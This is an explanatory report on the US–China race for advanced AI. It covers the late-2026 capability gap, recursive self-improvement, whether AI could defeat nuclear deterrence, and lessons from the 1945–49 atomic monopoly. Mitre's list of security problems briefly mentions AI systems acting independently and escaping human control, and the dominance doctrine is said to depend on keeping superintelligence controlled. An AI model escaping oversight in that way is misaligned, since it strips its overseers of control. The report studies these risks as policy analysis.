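# Which state gets advanced AI first, and what that means for global security

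## What does it mean for a state to get advanced AI first?

In discussions of international security, advanced AI means artificial intelligence strong enough to change the balance of power between states. Many officials and analysts treat its development as a race, above all between the United States and China. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that every month counts because the American lead is only six to nine months. Both examples come from *China's AI runs on American chips*, an essay by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk. But AI development has no set endpoint, and states don't each compete as a single developer, so "first" is hard to define.

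### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. One AGI system could do the jobs of a programmer, a logistics planner and an intelligence analyst. The exact definition isn't settled. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, contributors could choose their own definitions. Most described a system that does a wide range of important tasks at human level or better, with some autonomy.

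Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work. It might, for example, find a way to track submarines that human physicists had missed. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

The other terms come from nuclear strategy and international relations. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker can't destroy submarines it can't find. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), uses them to show how AI might matter without being a weapon itself. In a thought experiment that the paper doesn't offer as a forecast, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the field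 makes a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state that could reliably destroy every rival's nuclear forces before they fired would have such an advantage. Whether AI could ever make this possible is much disputed.

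A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. For example, a government might train a model to find flaws in software so that it can patch its own networks. The same model could find ways into a neighbour's networks, and the neighbour would have no good way to tell which use the government intends. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think this problem is unusually bad with AI because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

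### Four ways to be first

The earliest milestone is when a firm finishes training a model, which for a while only its own staff can use. Customers get access later, and the delay seems to differ between the United States and China. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

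The delay between completing a model and releasing it can change which state appears to be first. Suppose an American firm completes a model in January and releases it in July, while a Chinese firm completes an equally good one in May and releases it the same month. China would be first by two months going by release dates, even though the United States finished training four months earlier, which outsiders may not have known.

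Neither date shows when a military can use the technology. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, who often said the decisive factor was whether armed forces can work AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A state with the second-best model but faster procurement could therefore be the first to use advanced AI in its armed forces.

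Getting advanced AI first can also mean being first to reach the stage at which AI speeds up AI research. AI research is mostly software work, so, as ChinaTalk points out, a model that codes autonomously can help build its successor. This stage has no clear starting point, since programmers already use AI to write code, but people who expect a runaway lead tend to have this milestone in mind.

The list could be longer. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the RAND volume, count five separate races between the United States and China alone. This matters for security because a state can be ahead in one sense and behind in another, and rivals mostly see release dates, which may be the least informative measure.

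### Firms hold the models

Private firms, not governments, build the leading models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese firms include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. "The United States leads" means that firms under American jurisdiction have the best models. The American state itself leads only as far as it can direct those firms, restrict what they offer and to whom, or use what they make.

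Even a firm's nationality can be unclear. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind as both American and British in one dataset and as only American in another.

The American government's most visible lever is limiting exports to China of the most capable AI chips, which American companies develop. Anthropic considers these controls very successful, but it competes with Chinese labs and wants the controls tightened, so its view is weak evidence by itself. Still, the difference in computing power ("compute") looks large. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have roughly sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese startups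 MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

China's position is odder because most of its leading firms publish the weights of their best models. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, explains that after release the developer can no longer monitor users, cut them off or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. If a Chinese firm took the lead and published as usual, every other state with enough chips could be running the same model within days. To keep the lead, the Chinese government would have to block the release. The leading American models are closed, meaning they stay on servers that the developer controls, so the US government could still restrict access to them.

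### The gap in late 2026

The United States leads now. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The data end in December 2025 and are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into one score.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the same index to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It estimated the gap at four months, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

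For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. They tested significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these reruns, they counted it as having caught up. This test is generous to open models, and the gap would have been six months if the researchers had required a strictly higher score.

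The researchers also give two reasons why they may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best work. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for the second reason, though this is one author's personal estimate.

The US and China each have both open and closed models. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, for example, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people treat the gap between closed and open models as the gap between the US and China.

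AISI measured a narrower skill, hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and also tested them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. That makes the gap 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

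AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and the simulated networks have no active defenders. It also warns against using these results to infer anything about capabilities other than hacking. The results don't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Newer figures mostly look worse for China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported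 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might widen the gap to nine months. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but AISI's finding of a closing gap looks less certain than it did in July.

A model's measured lag behind the frontier depends on the test. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of benchmarks in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model was five months behind.

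The American lead looks very different when it is expressed as a percentage. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the lead had collapsed to 2.7%, and that the US and China had traded first place several times since early 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the lead at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The Stanford number comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 there, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. These ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The votes do show which answers people prefer, but they are weak evidence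 of how well either model can do a long and difficult job.

In late 2026, China's best public models appear to be about six to eight months behind America's, and the gap between unreleased models may be larger.

Neither Epoch's index nor AISI's hacking research measures national power. The index records how well one model does on tests, and AISI studied hacking to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before similar skills become freely available. Neither covers how many copies of a model a state has enough chips to run, whether its armed forces have adopted any of them, or what factories and warheads it already owns. Even enormous amounts of AI output don't automatically make a state more powerful. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to generate several times as much text in one day as all the books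 ever written. They judged that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had worked out how to use them.

### From a lead to a security outcome

Whether a lead makes the world more or less safe depends partly on its size. A seven-month advantage in writing software is a smaller lead than the ability to find a rival's submarines. The effect on safety may also depend on which state is ahead, because states differ in their aims and domestic constraints, and because a rival has to guess whether the leader will keep its promises once it is stronger.

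The third factor is what the leader does with the capability. It can hide it, share it widely (including with rivals), or share it only with chosen partners. This choice also affects the size of the lead. IFP estimates, as reported by ChinaTalk, that America's compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about half of that by distilling American models. A leader that shut out all outsiders might therefore pull further ahead. It would also leave its rivals guessing how far behind they were. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the danger of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

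## How large and lasting could the first state's advantage be?

Some writers on the AI race think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage and never lose it. If so, a lead of a few months could determine world politics for generations. Others expect an advantage more like past leads in aircraft or satellites, which were useful until rivals matched them. Researchers can measure the answers to some of the disputed questions, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, but other questions, such as whether a superintelligence could find every nuclear submarine, are much harder to settle.

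### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). It breaks down into five claims:

1. AI becomes good enough to do AI research, which speeds up AI progress.
2. The state that gets there first pulls further ahead, because its better AI does better research.
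3. It turns that AI on military problems and gets new weapons, or hacking tools that can disable a rival's forces.
4. These defeat nuclear retaliation, so even nuclear-armed rivals can't resist.
5. Rivals can't catch up before the leader uses its advantage.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true, so someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument about a 17% chance.

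Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in under a decade. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough. The example is good evidence that better technology can crush a large conventional army, but we can't learn much from it about nuclear retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

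*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it also assumes the leader can keep its superintelligence under control. If the leader can't, it doesn't get the advantage.

There is also a slower way for AI to shift power between states. Jim Mitre of RAND described both in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed these problems:

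- "wonder weapons" that appear suddenly and give a large advantage to whoever has them first
- "systemic shifts" in the balance of power as states adopt AGI at scale
- non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction with AI's help
- AI systems that act as independent players and might escape human control
- instability caused by the race itself

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on a rival's networks so thorough that the rival can't hit back with one of its own. A systemic shift would come from many smaller changes. For example, AI might make it easier to find military forces than to hide them, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Being first matters a lot for a wonder weapon, but in a systemic shift it matters less than how well a state uses AI that its rivals may also have.

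### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI companies already use AI to build better AI, so a feedback loop exists. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers make the easy ones, and the loop has to be strong enough to overcome this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if three numbers multiply to more than one:

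- **The return to research.** Algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power for the same result. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
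- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more productive AI research becomes for each extra point on the index, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure is rising.

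The paper models a single developer, but its numbers can be used to work out whether a lead would widen by itself. Suppose two states have equal researchers and chips, but one is eight points ahead because its algorithms are better. (Epoch AI found an eight-point gap between the best closed and open models.) At 9% per point, the leader's AI makes its research effort about twice as large as the laggard's. However, the leader's algorithms are already 3.4 times more efficient, so it would need 3.4 times the effort to keep improving at the laggard's rate, and the laggard catches up. Above 15% per point, the leader pulls away instead.

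That's a simplification, because America's lead also depends on having far more chips. But it shows that a feedback loop can double a leader's research effort without making the lead grow.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the laboratories' own measurements, which all show increases. Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model puts the productivity gain at roughly four times, based on what its staff said. Anthropic also found that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

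None of these numbers measures how much faster AI itself improves. People often misjudge their own productivity, and writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as many discoveries. Research also needs experiments, and one estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on them in 2024 and 10% on the final training of its products. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI that codes faster will spend more time waiting for chips to run them.

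AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. It's easy to check whether a program runs faster, but much harder to check whether a new model design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double its speed. A spurt could still give a state a large temporary lead.

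It also would not be obvious when the loop had become strong enough for AI research to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without it. A state might therefore be extending its lead without knowing it, and a rival might panic over rapid progress that isn't self-amplifying.

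The claim that leads widen has had one early test. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Those models now exist, and China's best public models are only about six to eight months behind. It's too early to call the prediction false, but there is no sign yet of a runaway lead.

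### From faster research to new weapons

Even if AI research accelerated sharply, weapons research might not. Software researchers can test an idea by running it, but researchers working on submarine detection eventually have to test equipment at sea. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so.

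Experts disagree widely about how much AI will help science. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could even slow science down, because it can make good predictions from wrong theories, letting researchers keep those theories longer.

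The undersea-sensing example by Pruet and colleagues assumes the same tenfold speed-up as Microsoft's goal, but they do describe how AI could make submarines easier to find. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are extremely good at detecting such disturbances, but they only work when very cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. If AI helped to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, a navy could build large networks of detectors. Hidden submarines are central to the nuclear deterrents of three NATO countries and Russia. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

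Someone would then have to build the network, so the length of the lead matters as much as the speed of research. Suppose the leader gets AI that makes weapons research ten times faster, four months before its rival gets equally good AI. In those four months the leader does 40 months' worth of ordinary research, while the rival does four. If the result is a hacking tool that works immediately, the leader can use it while the rival is three years of research behind.

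If the result is a physical weapon that takes 18 months to build and deploy, the leader has the design in month 4 and the weapon in month 22. The rival starts fast research in month 4, reaches the same design by about month 8, and deploys it in about month 26. So the leader is the only one with the weapon for about four months, and by then the rival has had a year and a half to notice and prepare. If AI doesn't speed up research at all, the lead amounts to only four months of ordinary research, and the leader's new weapons will be little better than its rival's.

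Faster factories wouldn't change the length of the lead much if both sides got them. If AI cut the 18 months to three, the leader would have the weapon in month 7 and the rival in about month 11. The lead would still be about four months, although that time would cover far more research than before. It would last longer only if the leader's AI kept improving faster than the rival's, or if the leader used those four months to stop the rival.

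This makes hacking the most plausible wonder weapon, since software needs no factory. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, reports that in June 2025 he still thought no wonder weapon existed. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but the best public evidence comes from simulated networks without active defenders. A real military would defend its networks, and it can physically disconnect its most important systems from other networks ("air-gapping").

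### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Even a state with much better weapons has to worry about losing its own cities. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to remove this worry. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing the war on the ground. That's why North Korea, with about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, is quite safe from invasion.

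Fearon compares pre-nuclear war between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. So a state that leads in AI and has a vastly larger economy would still struggle to conquer a nuclear rival or force it to give up something vital.

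To escape this, the leader would need either to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire (a disarming first strike) or to have a near-perfect defence against the weapons that survive.

A first strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. The plan would involve thousands of steps, and the attacker couldn't rehearse it against the real target. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps to succeed and each had a 99.9% chance, the whole plan would have only about a 37% chance of working. Backup systems would improve those odds, but Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know the odds. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions that no one could check without starting a nuclear war.

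The rival can also make the attacker's job harder:

- It can build decoys. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from many sensors to pick out the real targets may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent the software.
- It can move weapons at random. An AI can't predict a coin toss if it has no information about how the coin was thrown.
- It can put weapons in places that are hard to reach. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
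- It can air-gap its command systems more strictly. A successful cyberattack on them would probably be temporary anyway, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived some other way. Smugglers get large amounts of drugs across borders, and a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear weapons, or hide them in a rival's territory years in advance. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

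These countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A world with nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities would be far worse than today's, even if deterrence still worked. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could be costly and risky, and that leaders might fear a first strike in a crisis even if nobody planned one. But he argues that the leading state would probably still be vulnerable.

### The reply from unforeseeable inventions

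Aschenbrenner expects AI to find ways around these problems. He imagines sensor networks that locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces from inside a country, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But he puts more weight on inventions that nobody can imagine yet, which might do things like disable nuclear weapons remotely. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale also thinks AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and deploy the weapons for a disarming strike.

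Predictions about what science can't do have a poor record. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Scientists discovered nuclear fission five years later, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. Pruet and colleagues cite more recent surprises, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI.

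Some arguments assume that a superintelligence could do anything physics doesn't forbid, which guarantees that every defence fails. Fearon calls this reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He adds that such an AI would also be a poor reason to race, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Fearon is right that this argument can't show that a disarming strike is likely, but he can't rule one out either. Most of his countermeasures take time and require the rival to know what it's defending against. Building decoys or moving submarines to a lake could take years. The danger is therefore greatest if the leading state makes a breakthrough quickly and in secret. But a state that moves fast also has the least time to test its plan, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested weapon.

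The rival would have AI too, and if it were only a few months behind, it could use that AI to look for weaknesses in its own forces. A disarming strike is much more plausible when the rival is several years behind, as in Aschenbrenner's main scenario. The current gap between the United States and China is much smaller than that.

### Advantages on the battlefield

AI could still help a state win wars below the nuclear level. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the benefit of being first would be real but small. His essay for the university's Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), considers smarter decisions and faster ones separately.

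Smarter decisions help less than we might expect because enemies try to be unpredictable. In 1940 Germany beat France with a surprise advance through the Ardennes forest. The plan was brilliant but risky, because French and British forces could have surrounded the attackers if they had understood it sooner. A superhuman planner might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be risky. The planner might also have strange blind spots, as current AI does, which an enemy could exploit.

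Pruet and colleagues are less sure that better planning brings only gradual gains. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. If one side's AI can plan far enough ahead to detect a trap and the other's can't, a small difference in planning ability could have a large effect.

On speed, Weisiger cites the war in Ukraine, where drones gave their users an advantage, so both sides responded with signal jammers and even simple nets. Any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target, so an AI-run army would lose a lot of equipment, and its success would depend on how fast factories could replace it. Weisiger also expects much of the benefit of speed to come from AI far less capable than AGI, and rivals may already have such AI.

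Fearon compares a state that has AGI with another advanced military, though. For the many countries without one, being behind could be disastrous. He notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had disputed with Armenia for decades. He also thinks better AI targeting could help China to disable American forces near Taiwan early in a war. On balance he expects AI to favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. But a lead that didn't let a state dominate the world might still decide who controls Taiwan.

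Weisiger argues that military victory doesn't guarantee obedience. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq quickly but couldn't build the political systems it wanted there. AI propaganda might even make this harder, because people who suspect that a message comes from a foreign AI could become more hostile to the occupier.

States can also prepare for a rival reaching AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), both of RAND, propose a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that its security wouldn't depend on getting there first.

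### Adoption across the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the focus on invention is a mistake. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies like electricity changed the balance of power as they spread through whole economies over decades. The state that gained the most had enough ordinary engineers to put them to use, and it wasn't always the one that invented them.

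Ding's clearest case is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan, which was ahead in consumer electronics and some computer chips, would become the world's leading economy. It didn't, and Ding thinks one reason is that the United States spread computing more widely.

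Drawing on work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre told the Senate that for armed forces, too, adopting a new technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. RAND (2026) treats adoption across the economy as a separate race from the one to develop AGI, and adds that accidents and misuse reduce the benefits a country keeps.

AI adoption looks slow so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If adoption continues at that pace, a lead of several months in the best model will hardly affect the size of a country's economy.

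The main objection to Ding is that superintelligence could handle its own adoption. Unlike electricity, an AI might be able to redesign factories to make use of it. Fearon doubts that intelligence is the main bottleneck, because a new weapon or production process needs thousands of decisions by people with different interests, and a clever plan doesn't make them agree. This argument is persuasive while people and organisations still do most of the work, but weaker if robots end up running the factories.

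Aschenbrenner expects this, with economies growing by tens of percent a year and the leader's economy dwarfing all others within a decade. The leader would gain such a large and lasting advantage only if rivals couldn't quickly copy its growth. An economy growing at 30% a year would be about ten times larger after a decade than one that started at the same size and grew at 3%. But if the rival's growth also rose to 30% after one year, the leader's economy would stay only about 26% larger.

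Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms, or the model itself, from American labs if security stayed at its 2024 level. He suggests that someone could explain the most important algorithmic ideas in a one-hour phone call. He says this to argue for much better security, but it also means that the lasting advantage he predicts depends on secrets he thinks the labs are bad at keeping.

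### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

One state has had a revolutionary weapon to itself before. The United States was the only state with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949.

The monopoly did bring benefits. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed. Afterwards the bomb served mostly as insurance while the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947 and a much larger Soviet army remained in central Europe. The bomb also made it easier for the United States to promise to defend Western Europe when it helped found NATO in April 1949.

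But the American nuclear monopoly didn't let the United States impose its will. The Soviet Union turned Eastern Europe into a bloc of communist states and supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. From June 1948 to May 1949 it blocked the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain in response, but the city kept going because of an airlift of food and coal. This supports Weisiger's doubt that even a new nuclear monopoly would let a state win its everyday disputes.

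One reason is that the United States had few bombs at first. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each took a team of about 40 people two days to assemble, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American leaders didn't want to start such a war, so the monopoly is weaker evidence of what a ruthless leader would have done.

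The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet scientists were highly capable, but they also had stolen designs, above all from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. Their first device was a near copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

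AI could give the first state to have it a stronger position than the atomic bomb gave the United States under Truman. AI might help design its successors and speed up their production, which a bomb can't do. A state with enough chips could also run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it had one, so it wouldn't have to wait years for a useful arsenal. But the AI leader would be worse off in one respect, because its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had none until 1949, whereas Russia now has thousands and China has hundreds.

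## Does it matter which state leads?

The American nuclear monopoly frightened Moscow far more than London, although the bombs could have destroyed either city. British leaders didn't expect the United States to attack them. So it mattered which state had the bomb, but even a close ally didn't want to depend on the United States. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, a year after Congress had ended most of the two countries' wartime nuclear cooperation.

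Which state leads in AI could matter because states differ in their aims, the domestic checks on their rulers, their ability to make promises that others believe, and their alliances. These traits don't always go together. For example, a repressive state can be content with its borders, and a state can hold free elections and still break its promises to other countries.

### Aims

International relations scholars distinguish status quo states, which want to keep the present order, from revisionist states, which want to change it, for example by taking territory. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses Taiwan to show why the difference matters. Suppose AI makes ordinary missiles much better at finding and hitting ships, aircraft and launchers. If China gets this capability first, it can disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those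 forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting would make them more so.

If Taiwan and the United States get advanced AI first, a Chinese invasion fleet would be much easier to hit as it crossed the strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide. China would then have more reason not to invade. A revisionist state has to attack to get what it wants, while a defender only has to make the attacker's losses too high, so the same missiles make war more likely if the revisionist gets them first and less likely if the defender does. Fearon adds that a revisionist's sudden lead is more dangerous than one that everybody saw coming, because with enough time the defender can hide and spread out its forces or use the same AI to counter the attacker.

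States disagree about who the revisionist is, though. China's government considers Taiwan its own territory and American arms sales to the island a form of interference. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, promises that China will never seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence, but refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. Some evidence supports the promise. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. But it has also built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims there. China looks revisionist in its own region, but the evidence that it wants to rule far beyond it is much weaker.

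The United States built much of the present international order and benefits from it, so it has less reason to overturn that order. For four years it could also have attacked the Soviet Union without nuclear retaliation, and it didn't. But in 2003, when it had no military equal, it invaded Iraq and removed a government that hadn't attacked it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Beijing is unlikely to see that as a defence of the status quo.

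The members of a coalition of democracies would have different aims. Japan, for example, worries most about China, and Poland about Russia. These differences would make it hard for the members to agree to start an aggressive war, or to agree quickly on how to respond to one.

China's government may not be trying to get superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who thinks that people tied to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for dominance. American firms have promoted that story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling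 Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

This evidence comes mostly from public behaviour, which a state with a secret programme would control. Chinese firms may also be racing even if Beijing isn't. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

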